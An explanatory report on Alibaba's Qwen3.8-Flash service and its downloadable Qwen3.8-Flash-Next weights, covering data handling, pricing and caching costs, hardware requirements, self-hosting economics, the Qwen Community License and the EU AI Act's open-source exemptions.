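The region a customer selects determines where Alibaba stores prompts and answers, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Select region and deployment mode* (2026). The deployment scope, a separate setting, determines where the model processes them. Alibaba Cloud's *Regions and service deployment scopes* advises customers with legal requirements to choose a scope with geographic boundaries, and recommends the Global scope to everyone else because it has more machines available.

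A customer who connects to Frankfurt with the EU scope gets storage in Frankfurt and processing in the EU. With the Global scope, the data is still stored in Frankfurt, but machines outside the EU may process the prompt. The EU and US scopes cost about a third more for input than Global.

The Responses API stores each response by default so that the next request can refer to it without resending the conversation. These references work for seven days. Developers can turn storage off, but then they have to resend the earlier messages. Alibaba may still have the text after a reference expires, so customers with strict retention rules should ask for a deletion date in their contract.

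Alibaba Cloud promises in its FAQ that it never uses customers' data to train models and that it encrypts the data in transit. Its servers still have to decrypt a prompt to answer it. Outsiders cannot easily check the promise about training, so a customer with confidential data would want it in the contract. Resellers also see the prompts sent through them, and they have their own terms.

Built-in tools pass some information on to other services. Alibaba says it does not send the original question to search engines. Alibaba Cloud's *Web search* explains that the system removes sensitive details, extracts key fragments and rewrites the query several times. This reduces the risk of a leak, but a search for a rare disease or an unannounced merger can be revealing even without a name.

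Two other features can expose sensitive information. To connect the model to an outside service through MCP, the developer may have to include an access token in the request, which lets Alibaba's servers log in to that service. The Responses API accepts PDF files only from a public web address, so a company would have to put a confidential document online, at least briefly, or convert it to text or images first.

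Operators who run Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on their own machines avoid sending data to Alibaba, but any outside search engine they use still receives the model's queries. Without Alibaba's rewriting, those queries may arrive exactly as the model wrote them. Operators who rent a server or use another company's hosted copy have to trust that provider instead.

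## What each costs to use

Customers of Qwen3.8-Flash pay Alibaba for every token they use. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next costs nothing to download, but the people who run it pay for the machine whether it is busy or idle.

### Alibaba's prices

Alibaba's launch prices were reportedly $0.16 per million input tokens and $0.47 per million output tokens, or 1 yuan and 3 yuan in China. By the early afternoon of 27 August, Alibaba had cut the Chinese prices to 0.8 yuan for input and 2.7 yuan for output, and was charging 0.1 yuan for cached input, according to Jiemian News' *Qwen3.8-Flash上线千问AI平台* (2026).

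The fees for explicit caching still seem to be based on the original input price. In Beijing, Alibaba Cloud charges 1.25 yuan per million tokens to create a cache and 0.1 yuan to read it, which are 125% and 10% of 1 yuan. CloudPrice, a directory of AI prices, lists international fees of $0.20 and $0.016, the same percentages of $0.16. One of the four providers in the directory still charges $0.16 for input, while the other three charge $0.15. No fee similarly reflects the original output price of 3 yuan.

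The price also depends on where the model runs. These are Alibaba Cloud's prices in yuan per million tokens.

| Deployment scope | Input | Cached input | Output | Creating an explicit cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, and Global in other regions | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 1.25 |
| International (Singapore), EU, US, Hong Kong | 1.094 | 0.117 | 3.427 | 1.458 |

Alibaba Cloud's page listed the same prices in early November, ten weeks after the launch. The page leaves out promotions and discounts, so some customers may pay less.

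In yuan, the second group pays 37% more for input and 27% more for output. The difference is smaller in dollars because Alibaba Cloud converts its international prices at about 7.3 yuan to the dollar, well above the market rate. Model Compare, another price directory, lists input at $0.15 internationally and $0.119 in China, a 26% difference, and output at $0.47 and $0.401, a 17% difference.

Qwen3.8-Flash is much cheaper than Alibaba's larger models. CloudPrice lists Qwen3.7-Plus at $0.32 for input and $1.28 for output, and Qwen3.8-Max at $1.65 and $4.95.

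### The bill for one long agent session

Input makes up most of an agent's bill because the agent resends its conversation at every step. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a speed test that replays 393 recorded sessions from the coding tool Claude Code. In runs with a DeepSeek model, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. More than 95% of the input in such sessions can come from the cache.

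Suppose an agent makes 100 requests averaging 88,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens each, for a total of 8.8 million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens. Output per request is higher than in the DeepSeek runs because Qwen3.8-Flash-Next reasons at length.

| | Beijing, no cache hits | Beijing, 95% cached | International, no cache hits | International, 95% cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 7.04 yuan | 0.35 yuan | $1.32 | $0.07 |
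| Cached input | – | 0.84 yuan | – | $0.13 |
| Output | 0.27 yuan | 0.27 yuan | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Total | 7.31 yuan | 1.46 yuan | $1.37 | $0.25 |

Caching most of the input cuts the bill by about four-fifths, so smaller charges make up a larger share of it. For example, ten web searches in Singapore would add about $0.10, or 40% of the cached total.

The figures in the table are based on implicit caching, which has no creation fee. An explicit cache does have one, but it saves money overall once the agent has reused it a single time. In Beijing, creating the cache and reading it once costs 1.35 yuan per million tokens, compared with 1.60 yuan for sending the same text twice at full price.

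Caching also lowers what customers pay in practice. OpenRouter divides its Qwen3.8-Flash traffic into two groups. In the larger group, which accounts for 88% of the tokens, 85.8% of the input came from the cache and the average price was $0.035 per million input tokens, less than a quarter of the list price. In the smaller group, 46.7% of the input came from the cache and the average price was $0.088.

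### File sizes and the smallest tested machines

Large models usually run on GPUs, chips with their own fast memory. The 16-bit files of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next take up 360 GB and the FP8 version about 186 GB, both more than the 141 GB of memory on a large GPU such as Nvidia's H200. The developers of vLLM and SGLang have tested the model on the following machines, among others.

| Machine | GPU memory | Version of the model | Location of the n-gram table | Guide |
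|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Nvidia GB300s | 576 GB | 16-bit | GPU memory | vLLM |
| One Nvidia GB300 | 288 GB | FP8 | GPU memory | vLLM |
| Eight Nvidia H100s | 640 GB | FP8 | Ordinary memory | vLLM |
| One AMD MI355X | 288 GB | Four-bit | GPU memory | vLLM |
| One Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB | Four-bit | Ordinary memory | SGLang |
| Two Nvidia DGX Sparks | 256 GB, shared with the processors | Four-bit | Shared memory | SGLang |
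| One Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB, shared with the processor | Four-bit | Solid-state drive | SGLang |

At launch, vLLM's smallest tested setup for the FP8 version was two GB300s, according to Akash Network, a cloud marketplace. vLLM's guide now lists one as the minimum, but recommends a single GPU only for evaluation and development. To serve many users, it suggests four GB300s or eight H200s.

A machine that holds the weights may have little room left for the cache of earlier text. SGLang's guide reports room for 78,000 to about 170,000 tokens on the RTX PRO 6000, depending on the version and settings. All simultaneous conversations share this space, which is too small for even one conversation that fills the native window of 262,144 tokens. A single DGX Spark has similar limits, but two together have room for 1.48 million tokens.

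### Holding the n-gram table in ordinary memory

The n-gram table takes up 102 GB at 16 bits and 51 GB at 8 bits. Ordinary computer memory is much slower than GPU memory, but each token needs only about 5 kilobytes of the table at 16 bits, and the software can fetch that data in advance.

In LMSYS's test of the 16-bit weights on four H200s, moving the table reduced the weights on each GPU from 90 to 65 GB. Speed changed by less than 0.1% with up to four simultaneous requests, and the output for four test prompts was identical. LMSYS did not report the effect under heavier use.

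Moving the table from the GPU to ordinary memory requires at least 51 GB of ordinary memory plus some headroom, according to vLLM's guide. HelixML's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on Eight GPUs* (2026) describes a server with 125 GiB of ordinary memory (about 134 GB) that ran two copies of the model. Its operators left both tables on the GPUs because they could not move them safely.

*Qwen3.8-Flash-Next NVFP4 on 2× NVIDIA DGX Spark (GB10) with SGLang* explains that moving the table doesn't help on a DGX Spark, because the processor and GPU share one pool of memory. On a single Spark, SGLang instead reads the table from the solid-state drive. In SGLang's tests, one Spark generated 27.5 tokens per second for a single user, compared with 47.4 for two Sparks.

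### What smaller copies need and lose

Quantized copies with the same label can differ in size because their makers compress different parts. The four-bit copy in SGLang's guide stores the experts in four bits and the n-gram table in eight, and takes up about 135 GB. AMD's smallest four-bit copy also compresses the attention layers to eight bits and takes up about 125 GB. The copy described in *Qwen3.8 Flash Next NVFP4* leaves the table at 16 bits and takes up 186 GB, so it saves no space compared with Qwen's FP8 version.

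The labels on Unsloth's smallest copies are also misleading. The 72.5 GB file that Willison tried had a one-bit label, but spread across 180 billion parameters it averages about 3.2 bits each:

72.5 billion bytes × 8 / 180 billion ≈ 3.2

The file must therefore store much of the model at higher precision than the label indicates. It fits in the memory of a DGX Spark or a 96 GB desktop computer, leaving some room for the cache.

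Little evidence shows how much quality the smaller copies lose. SGLang's developers tested two four-bit copies on all 1,319 school math problems in GSM8K, with reasoning off, and got scores between 96.9% and 97.3%. vLLM's guide gives 96.5% to 96.7% for one of AMD's four-bit copies. These results show that the copies work, but neither guide gives a score for the 16-bit weights under the same conditions. The problems are also too easy to reveal much damage, since the model solves almost all of them.

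The maker of the 186 GB copy compared the compressed expert weights with the originals and found a typical error of about 9%, which is normal for the format. They never ran the model, so the effect on the model's answers is unknown. Unsloth claims "superior accuracy" for its compression method but lists no scores on its page for its copies of this model. Users who choose a very small copy should test it on their own tasks first.

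### Why 6 billion active parameters still need so much memory

A model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next therefore needs about 12 billion operations per token, compared with 54 billion for Qwen3.8-27B, which uses all its parameters for every token. But the 16-bit weights of Qwen3.8-27B take up about 54 GB, less than a sixth as much as those of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

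The memory requirement is high because the active parameters change with every token. In each layer, the router chooses ten of the 512 routed experts, but only when the token reaches that layer. All of the experts, unlike the n-gram table, therefore have to be ready in fast memory. SemiAnalysis describes the table as a way to add capacity by using more memory rather than more computation.

On a busy server, most experts are in use at any moment. If the router chose evenly, the share of a layer's routed experts needed for a batch of 100 tokens would be

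1 − (1 − 10/512)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86, or 86%

The GPU reads nearly all the weights for such a batch, but only once for all 100 tokens. A server with one user reads far fewer weights at each step, but that user still has to pay for enough memory to hold all of them. The design is therefore most economical for an operator with many simultaneous users, such as Alibaba.

Prices roughly follow the amount of computation. CloudPrice lists the hosted Qwen3.8-27B at $0.40 for input and $2.55 for output. That output price is more than five times that of Qwen3.8-Flash, even though the 27B model's weights need much less memory.

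### Measured throughput

SemiAnalysis measures the model's speed in InferenceX, its series of hardware tests, using the recorded coding sessions from AgentX. *Qwen 3.8 Flash Next 176B-A6B* gives results for Nvidia's H100 and H200, and *Running Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on B300* gives them for the newer B300. Throughput, the number of tokens each chip processes per second across all users, falls as the operator gives each user a faster response.

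| Chip and weights | Output speed for each user (tokens per second) | Throughput per chip (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| H100, FP8 | 44 | 4,983 |
| H100, FP8 | 104 | 4,914 |
| H200, FP8 | 44 | 16,508 |
| H200, FP8 | 104 | 13,308 |
| B300, four-bit | 100 | 72,091 |
| B300, four-bit | 150 | 47,295 |

The tests used SGLang and multi-token prediction. The replayed sessions contain synthetic text, which would be unrealistically easy or hard to predict, so SemiAnalysis fixed the number of drafted tokens accepted per round at 3.24, which it had measured separately. The B300 results date from 27 August, one day after the release, and newer software may be faster. The B300's lead over the H200 comes partly from its smaller four-bit weights.

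These totals include input, most of which the server reads from its cache. On the H200, about 15 sessions ran at once at 44 tokens per second each, so together they produced at most 660 output tokens per second, or no more than 4% of the total.

Other published figures count only output tokens and look much lower. HelixML ran two copies of the FP8 version on eight RTX PRO 6000s and generated 3,340.5 tokens per second with up to 64 simultaneous requests. SGLang's guide reports 861 tokens per second from a four-bit copy on one RTX PRO 6000 with 64 requests. LMSYS reached 540 tokens per second for a single user on four Nvidia B200s.

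The best settings depend on how busy the server is. HelixML found that drafting three tokens ahead increased speed by 72% for a single request but reduced it by 4.6% for 32 simultaneous requests. Drafting uses computing power that is idle when there are few requests, but a busy server needs that power for other users' requests.

### When renting GPUs breaks even

A company that rents GPUs to run Qwen3.8-Flash-Next breaks even when it processes as many tokens as the same money would buy from Alibaba:

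tokens per month = monthly rent / blended API price

Runpod, a cloud company that tested the FP8 version, rents four H200s for $18.36 an hour, or about $13,400 for a month of 730 hours. The blended price is the average price of all tokens, both input and output. For the agent session above, with 95% of input cached, it is $0.247 for 8.9 million tokens, or $0.0277 per million. The company would therefore need to process

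$13,400 / $0.0277 per million ≈ 484 billion tokens a month

To break even, four rented H200s would have to process 184,000 tokens per second, day and night, or about 54,000 agent sessions a month. At the throughput SemiAnalysis measured, they process about 66,000 tokens per second, so even running constantly they would do only about 36% of the work needed. They would cost $18.36 per hour to rent and process about $6.60 worth of tokens per hour at Alibaba's prices.

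The result doesn't depend on the exact mix of tokens. If output made up 4% of the total, the highest share consistent with SemiAnalysis' H200 result, the blended price would rise to about $0.041 per million tokens. The company would still need 126,000 tokens per second, almost twice the measured throughput.

### How caching changes the result

Without cache hits, the session's blended price would rise to $0.154 per million tokens, and the break-even point would fall to about 33,000 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis measured twice that throughput on the four H200s, but with heavy caching. The GPUs would be much slower if they had to process all of the input again at every step.

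vLLM's guide includes a test without reusable text. One AMD MI355X with a four-bit copy received random prompts of about 8,000 tokens and wrote answers of about 1,000, with 32 requests running at once. It generated 1,282 output tokens per second, or about 4,600 answers an hour. At the international price, Alibaba would charge about $0.00167 for each answer:

8,000 × $0.15 / 1,000,000 + 1,000 × $0.47 / 1,000,000 = $0.00167

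The work an MI355X does in an hour would therefore cost about $7.70 through the API. Renting the chip cost an average of $4.71 an hour in July 2026, according to Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200 Infographic* (2026). Renting would cost the same as the API if the chip were busy about 61% of the time.

Self-hosting can therefore be cheaper for a steady stream of unrelated documents, while Alibaba's discount on cached input makes its service cheaper for long agent sessions. But a company with a large pile of documents can often wait for the results and use batch processing, which Alibaba offers only in Beijing, at half the Chinese price. That would reduce the API bill to about $3.10 an hour, less than the rent.

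Self-hosters also have to manage their own caches. When a server runs several copies of the model, each copy has its own cache, so a request sent to the wrong copy has to be processed from the beginning. In one HelixML test, only 35.9% of the input came from the cache. Sending more requests to the copy with the matching text raised this to 47.9%, but repeat requests took 15% longer to start because that copy was busier. Estimating each copy's load more accurately worked better, and in another test it cut the wait for a repeat request from 2.5 seconds to 0.29.

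### How idle time and cheaper chips change it

Few companies keep their GPUs busy around the clock. If staff use the model eight hours a day, 22 days a month, a rented server is idle 76% of the time. The four H200s would then need to process about 763,000 tokens per second during working hours, more than eleven times their measured throughput.

Runpod also has a serverless option that starts the GPUs on demand and bills only while they are running. The rate is higher, at $23.72 an hour, but 176 working hours would cost about $4,200 instead of $13,400. Serverless is cheaper if the GPUs run for less than 77% of the month. The first user of the day would have to wait for the server to start, which took about 11 minutes on Runpod and can take longer on a new machine that has to download the weights. Even at full speed, the serverless H200s would cost more than three times as much per hour as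 the same agent sessions through Alibaba.

Newer chips come closer to breaking even. At the measured 72,091 tokens per second, a B300 would process about $7.20 worth of agent traffic per hour at Alibaba's prices, so at full load it would pay for itself if it rented for less than that. Signal65 found an average rent of $7.80 per hour for the B200, a related chip with less memory, so a B300 would probably have to rent for less than the usual rate to break even.

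Companies that own their chips have much lower costs. SemiAnalysis estimates that a large cloud company pays $1.22 an hour to own and run an H200 and $2.26 for a B300. At those rates, four H200s would cost $4.88 an hour and break even if busy about 74% of the time. Alibaba's prices are therefore plausible for an efficient operator with enough customers, although Alibaba's own costs are not public.

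For a single user, a DGX Spark running non-stop at 27.5 tokens per second would produce output worth less than $0.05 an hour at Alibaba's prices, or about $34 a month. Processing input would add to that value, but a person who buys a Spark only to avoid Alibaba's charges would still take a long time to recover the cost.

None of these calculations includes the time of the people who run the server. Runpod's four H200s crashed at startup until its engineers changed a setting, and HelixML stopped testing when the air entering its server became too hot. Staff time adds the most to the cost per token at small companies, because they process fewer tokens.

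### Prices from other hosts

Some companies host the downloadable weights of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and sell access by the token, subject to the licence. Their customers can use the model without renting a whole GPU or sending their prompts to Alibaba.

CloudPrice lists one provider of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, at $0.12 for input, $0.40 for output and $0.01 for cached input. With 95% of its input cached, the example session would cost about $0.18 from that provider, compared with $0.25 from Alibaba's international service.

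That listing may describe Alibaba's own service. Its three prices match Alibaba's Beijing prices when converted to dollars and rounded to the nearest cent, and the directory lists a context window of one million tokens, the default for Qwen3.8-Flash. Alternatively, the provider may have copied Alibaba's prices and extended the window. FlexAI, which hosts the weights, charges $0.15 for input, the same as Alibaba's international price.

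Outside hosts therefore do not seem to be much cheaper than Alibaba. A customer comparing hosts should check the price of cached input first, since it has a large effect on the cost of agent sessions. If a host charged $0.12 for all input, cached or not, the example session would cost about $1.10, more than four times Alibaba's price. The customer should also check which quantized version the host runs and how long a context it accepts.

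## What the licence on the downloadable weights allows

Most companies can use Qwen3.8-Flash-Next commercially without paying Alibaba or asking for permission. The main exceptions are companies that sell access to language models or sell AI assistants for coding and office work. They need a separate licence from Qwen, however small they are.

These rules come from the Qwen Community License 1.0, which covers only the downloadable weights. Customers of Qwen3.8-Flash never receive the weights, so their rights depend on their contract with Alibaba or a reseller.

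### The permission and its conditions

Much of the licence's wording comes from the MIT License, a short, permissive software licence. Anyone who obtains a copy of the model may use, change, share and sell it without paying a fee. Qwen added explicit rights to deploy, host and fine-tune it. The permission covers the weights, configuration files, inference code and documentation, according to the full text on the model's Hugging Face discussion page. Anyone who passes on the files must include the copyright notice and the permission notice.

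A company must also display the model's name prominently in the user interface of any commercial product that uses the model and has more than 100 million monthly active users or US$20 million in monthly revenue. It is unclear whether a supermarket with a small chatbot should count the chatbot's revenue or the whole supermarket's. It is also unclear which name a fine-tuned version should carry, or what to do if a product has no user interface.

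The strictest condition depends on a company's business as well as on how it uses the model. If "the licensee or any of its affiliates" runs a "Model as a Service" or "AI Work Assistant" business, the licensee must get a separate licence before using the model for any commercial purpose. Amazon, for example, sells access to language models through its cloud division, so it would need a separate licence even for a chatbot that helps shoppers choose shoes. If a cloud company bought a start-up, the start-up could lose its right to use the model without a separate licence. The licence does not define "affiliate", so companies that share only a minority investor with an AI business cannot be sure whether the condition applies to them.

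| Term | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model as a Service | Giving third parties access to a language model or to fine-tuning, for example through an API, with meaningful control over inputs, parameters or training data | Merely relaying requests to models that others host |
| AI Work Assistant | An independent AI product mainly for coding or office productivity, such as Alibaba's Qoder and QwenWork | Single-purpose tools, such as translators; assistants for other fields, such as Alibaba's shopping and map assistants; assistants that are a feature of a product with another main purpose |

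Companies in these businesses may still use the model internally without a separate licence, as long as no third party gets access to the software, its outputs or its capabilities. The word "outputs" makes this exemption narrow. A cloud company could let its staff summarise meeting notes with the model, but a programmer who used it to write part of a product would be passing its output on to customers. On a strict reading, sending a supplier an email written by the model would also break the condition.

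Qwen offers no warranty for the model or its output, and users must obey the law and respect other people's intellectual property. The licence doesn't list banned uses or restrict where the model can be used. It also has no clause on patents, how long the permission lasts, or which country's law governs disputes. The copyright holder is listed only as "Qwen", without a company name, but questions go to an address at QwenCloud, Alibaba's sales platform.

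### How the terms apply to five businesses

A bank that uses the model to summarise contracts for its own staff needs no separate licence, as long as no company in its corporate group runs one of the two restricted businesses. It may also send the summaries to clients, because the ban on sharing output applies only to companies that rely on the internal-use exemption. The bank would need that exemption if a sister company sold, for example, an AI office assistant. Banking groups often have one subsidiary that runs software for the others. If that subsidiary gives a sister company access to the model, the licence does not make clear whether the sister company counts as a "third party".

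A shop can probably run a customer-support chatbot without a separate licence too, since the chatbot is not for coding or office work. The doubt comes from the definition of Model as a Service. Customers type the questions, and a lawyer could argue that this gives them "meaningful" control over part of the input. But Qwen lists the shopping assistant of Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, as an example of what is not an AI Work Assistant, and that exclusion would achieve little if every chatbot counted as Model as a Service anyway. The definition more likely targets services that let customers use the model for their own purposes. A shop that takes in more than $20 million a month would probably also have to display the model's name.

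A start-up that sells a coding assistant needs a separate licence before its first sale. A hobbyist who gives one away probably does not, because the condition applies to a "business" with a "commercial purpose". A free trial from a company that plans to charge later is harder to classify. The exclusion for single-purpose tools might cover a program that only writes software tests, but translation is the only example Qwen gives.

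The licence is also unclear about assistants built into existing products. The exclusion should cover a coding helper in a program for making video games, because the helper is a feature of a product with another main purpose. A word processor is mainly for office productivity, but not necessarily AI-assisted office productivity, so the wording supports either reading.

A company that sells API access to the model clearly needs a separate licence, whatever its revenue and whether it offers the original weights or a fine-tuned version. It is less clear whether companies that rent out machines need one. A customer who loads the weights onto a rented GPU seems to be renting hardware, but an endpoint with the model already installed is much closer to Model as a Service.

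A service that only relays requests to another host does not need a separate licence to do so. Whether this is "mere relaying" could be disputed if the service adds its own instructions to each prompt or stores answers for reuse. The company running the service would also enter the restricted category if it hosted any language model for customers itself, including another developer's.

The coding start-up would be taking a risk if it tried to avoid the licence by calling a copy of the model on someone else's servers. Qwen grants permission to people who obtain a copy, and the start-up would never obtain one. But the licence defines "use" broadly, and the host's agreement with Qwen could impose terms on the host's customers.

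### Three licences in one month

In August 2026 Qwen released three sets of weights, each under a different licence. It published the largest, Qwen3.8-Max, on 12 August as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, followed by Qwen3.8-27B on 14 August and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on 26 August.

| Licence | Model | Duty to display the model's name | Who needs a separate licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Qwen3.8-27B | None | Nobody |
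| Qwen3.8-Max licence, as reported | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Above 100 million monthly users or $20 million monthly revenue | Model services and work assistants with revenue above $50 million in 12 months |
| Qwen Community License 1.0 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Above 100 million monthly users or $20 million monthly revenue | Model services and work assistants at any revenue |

Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the material if they keep the notices and mark the files they have changed. It also expressly grants patent rights and makes its copyright permission perpetual and irrevocable, two points that the Qwen Community License leaves open.

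The reported terms of the Max licence closely resemble those for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, apart from the revenue threshold. The Max licence exempts internal use and some single-purpose and non-productivity tools, according to the technology news site eWeek (2026). Reports differ on which revenue counts towards the threshold. eWeek refers to the business's total revenue, while *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* refers to revenue from services built on the model. A large company with a small AI product would need a licence if total revenue counts, but might not if only revenue from those services does.

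Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) describes the Max threshold as a safe harbour for small start-ups. The Qwen3.8-Flash-Next licence gives them no such protection. A company earning $1 million a year from a coding assistant could use the weights of Max, Alibaba's largest model, without a separate licence, but not those of the much smaller Flash-Next. Few start-ups could run Max, though, since its weights would take up 4.8 terabytes at 16 bits, more than 13 times as much as those of Flash-Next.

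Forkast also reports that the Max licence defines Model as a Service by the provider's control over inputs or parameters. The Flash-Next licence defines it by the customer's control. If the two licences use the same definition, Forkast has swapped the provider and the customer.

Qwen3.8-27B is legally the simplest choice for a small coding company. But it clearly trailed Flash-Next on some of Qwen's agent tests, so avoiding Flash-Next's licence could mean accepting a weaker agent.

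Qwen has used custom licence terms before. Alibaba Cloud's older *Qwen LICENSE AGREEMENT* required companies to request a licence if a commercial product had more than 100 million monthly active users. Under the new licence, passing that number only requires a company to display the model's name. Whether a company needs a separate licence now depends on its type of business instead of the number of users.

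Qwen's largest models, the Max series, were previously available only as a service, as with Qwen2.5-Max, according to Wallstreetcn's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*. The new Max licence gave developers access to weights that Qwen would previously have kept private. By contrast, developers of model services and work assistants have fewer rights with Flash-Next than they had with Qwen3-Next, the previous architecture preview, which Qwen released under Apache 2.0 in 2025.

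Users objected to the licence on the model's Hugging Face page, in one discussion titled "Why isn't it Apache 2.0 licensed?" and another with the words "Custom license?" and a sad face. Qwen does not appear to have replied to either. The objection has some merit, because the Qwen Community License places extra conditions on two fields of activity, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open source, does not accept licences that discriminate against any field.

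The price of a separate licence is not public. Early in August, TNW's *Alibaba wants to charge the biggest users of its ‘open’ AI model* reported that Alibaba planned to seek a share of large customers' revenue for its next open-weight model but had not settled the percentage. The plan followed the example of Moonshot, a Chinese AI company that can ask partners with more than $20 million in annual sales for up to 30%. That report concerned the biggest users, so it is a poor guide to what Qwen would charge a small host of Flash-Next.

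### Companies that offer the two products

Outside companies sell access to both products, but each product requires a different permission. Resellers of Qwen3.8-Flash, such as OpenRouter, Vercel and EmpirioLabs, don't need a copy of the weights, and their right to sell access comes from their agreements with Alibaba.

FlexAI, by contrast, hosts the weights of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and charges for access, which fits the definition of Model as a Service. The cloud company Vultr lists the model in its documentation, and if it serves the model to customers through an API, it also needs a separate licence. It is unclear whether either company has one. Such licences are usually private contracts, so a customer who depends on one of these hosts should ask whether it has a licence, because a host without one might have to withdraw the model at short notice.

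Nvidia distributes a four-bit copy under its own NVIDIA Open Model License. *Qwen3.8 Flash Next NVFP4* describes the copy as ready for commercial use and lists the Qwen licence under "additional information". Qwen's conditions also cover derivative works, and the compressed copy still contains Qwen's weights, so a company that plans to sell API access should not rely on Nvidia's licence alone.

### The open-source exemptions in the EU AI Act

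The European Union's AI Act relaxes some rules for open-source models, but Qwen3.8-Flash-Next probably does not qualify. TNW's *Qwen4’s architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (2026) raised the question of whether it does on release day.

Under Article 53, companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market must prepare technical documentation for regulators and provide information to businesses that build on the model. Neither duty applies to a model released under a free and open-source licence. Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there, with a similar exception for open-source models. Open-source developers must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

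To qualify, a licence must allow access, use, modification and distribution, and the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Qwen has published the weights, a technical report and a model card, so the licence is the main obstacle.

The European Commission interpreted these conditions in guidelines published on 18 July 2025. If a licence withholds any of the four rights, the Commission does not consider it free and open-source, according to Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*. The guidelines also list disqualifying terms, such as a requirement to obtain separate commercial licences for specific uses. The Qwen Community License imposes that requirement on model services and work assistants.

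Under Recital 103 of the Act, components provided for a price or otherwise monetised should not benefit from the exemptions, so a fee for the separate licence would strengthen the case against exempting Alibaba. The duty to display the model's name is less of a problem, because Recital 102 allows open-source licences to require credit for the original developer.

The Commission's test depends on the terms of the licence, not on how many users they affect, so it would seem weak for Alibaba to argue that the licence gives most users all four rights for free. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). The EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

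The exemptions are also unavailable to models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is almost certainly below that level. At six operations per active parameter per token, its pre-training would have reached the threshold only after

10²⁵ / (6 × 6 billion) ≈ 278 trillion tokens

Qwen trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion. If Flash-Next fails to qualify, the licence is therefore the likely reason.

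Losing the exemptions would mainly affect Alibaba. A European bank that downloads the model does not become responsible for Alibaba's paperwork, and might benefit from the extra documentation. Under the guidelines, a company that retrains the model generally takes on a developer's duties for its own changes only if the retraining uses more than a third of the original training computation, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

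Developers who release a complete application built on the model may qualify for a separate exemption in Article 2(12) of the Act, which covers AI systems under free and open-source licences. Kazeeva, a researcher at the Software Competence Center Hagenberg in Austria, criticises the Act for not defining such systems precisely. It could be hard to determine whether the exemption covers an open-source program that depends on weights under the Qwen licence.

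Version 1.0 of the licence has no clause that lets Qwen replace its terms later, so a new version would most likely apply only to later releases. TNW's warning that companies building on Qwen will inherit "whatever the licence eventually becomes" therefore goes too far for copies people already have. A company worried about later changes would still be safer with a model under Apache 2.0, which is expressly irrevocable.

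## Why Alibaba split the release

Alibaba has given a reason for each product, but it does not seem to have explained why it divided them as it did. In particular, nobody at the company appears to have said publicly why the weights have a restrictive licence when those of earlier previews and small Qwen models did not. Any account of its motives therefore depends partly on what Alibaba did before and after August 2026.

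The evidence is strongest for two motives. Alibaba published the weights so that outside software would be ready for Qwen4. It probably chose the licence to stop rivals from selling the model in competition with its own services.

### What Alibaba has said

In its model card, Qwen calls Qwen3.8-Flash-Next an "experimental preview" of the architecture behind Qwen4 and welcomes feedback "as we build what comes next". Before the release, Qwen said it wanted to give developers a chance to prepare for the full Qwen4 family, TechNode reported. Nvidia likewise describes the weights as a preview for developers "to experiment with and evaluate".

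Qwen offers the service for convenience. It recommends Qwen3.8-Flash to people who want "managed, scalable inference without infrastructure maintenance", meaning customers who would rather pay to use the model than maintain the servers to run it.

The request for feedback is plausible, since Qwen says user comments shaped Qwen3.6. But comments had little time to change Qwen4's basic design, which developers have to settle before training starts. Alibaba said at its annual cloud conference on 22 September, less than four weeks after the release, that Qwen4 was already in training, according to IT168's *阿里公布全模态模型新进展，Qwen4和下代视频模型均在训练中* (2026). Feedback from September could still have influenced post-training, the surrounding software and later models.

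At the same conference, Alibaba said it had opened its next architecture early and cut training costs by almost 90%, which restates the one-ninth claim. It promoted the model as exceptionally good value. IT168 calls this openly released model "Qwen3.8-Flash", so the confusion over names had lasted a month.

In November, when Alibaba published its results for the quarter to 30 September, chief executive Eddie Wu (吴泳铭) said the company would keep adding new technology to its "full-stack" AI business, which runs from chips to applications (程, 2026, *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期*). According to Yicai, chief financial officer Xu Hong (徐宏) promised to invest prudently, improve the return on capital and make free cash flow positive as soon as possible. These remarks show that Alibaba is under pressure to earn money from AI, but neither executive is reported to have mentioned the Flash models.

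### Earlier pairs of hosted and downloadable models

Alibaba had offered hosted and downloadable versions of the same models for at least a year. The dates below are for the weights.

| Date | Downloadable model | Alibaba's service | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2025 | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | The same model on Alibaba Cloud | Preview of the Qwen3.5 design |
| 24 February 2026 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen3.5-Flash | Low-cost model |
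| 16 April 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.6-Flash | Low-cost model |
| 12 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Qwen3.8-Max | Largest model |
| 26 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Qwen3.8-Flash | Preview of the Qwen4 design and low-cost model |

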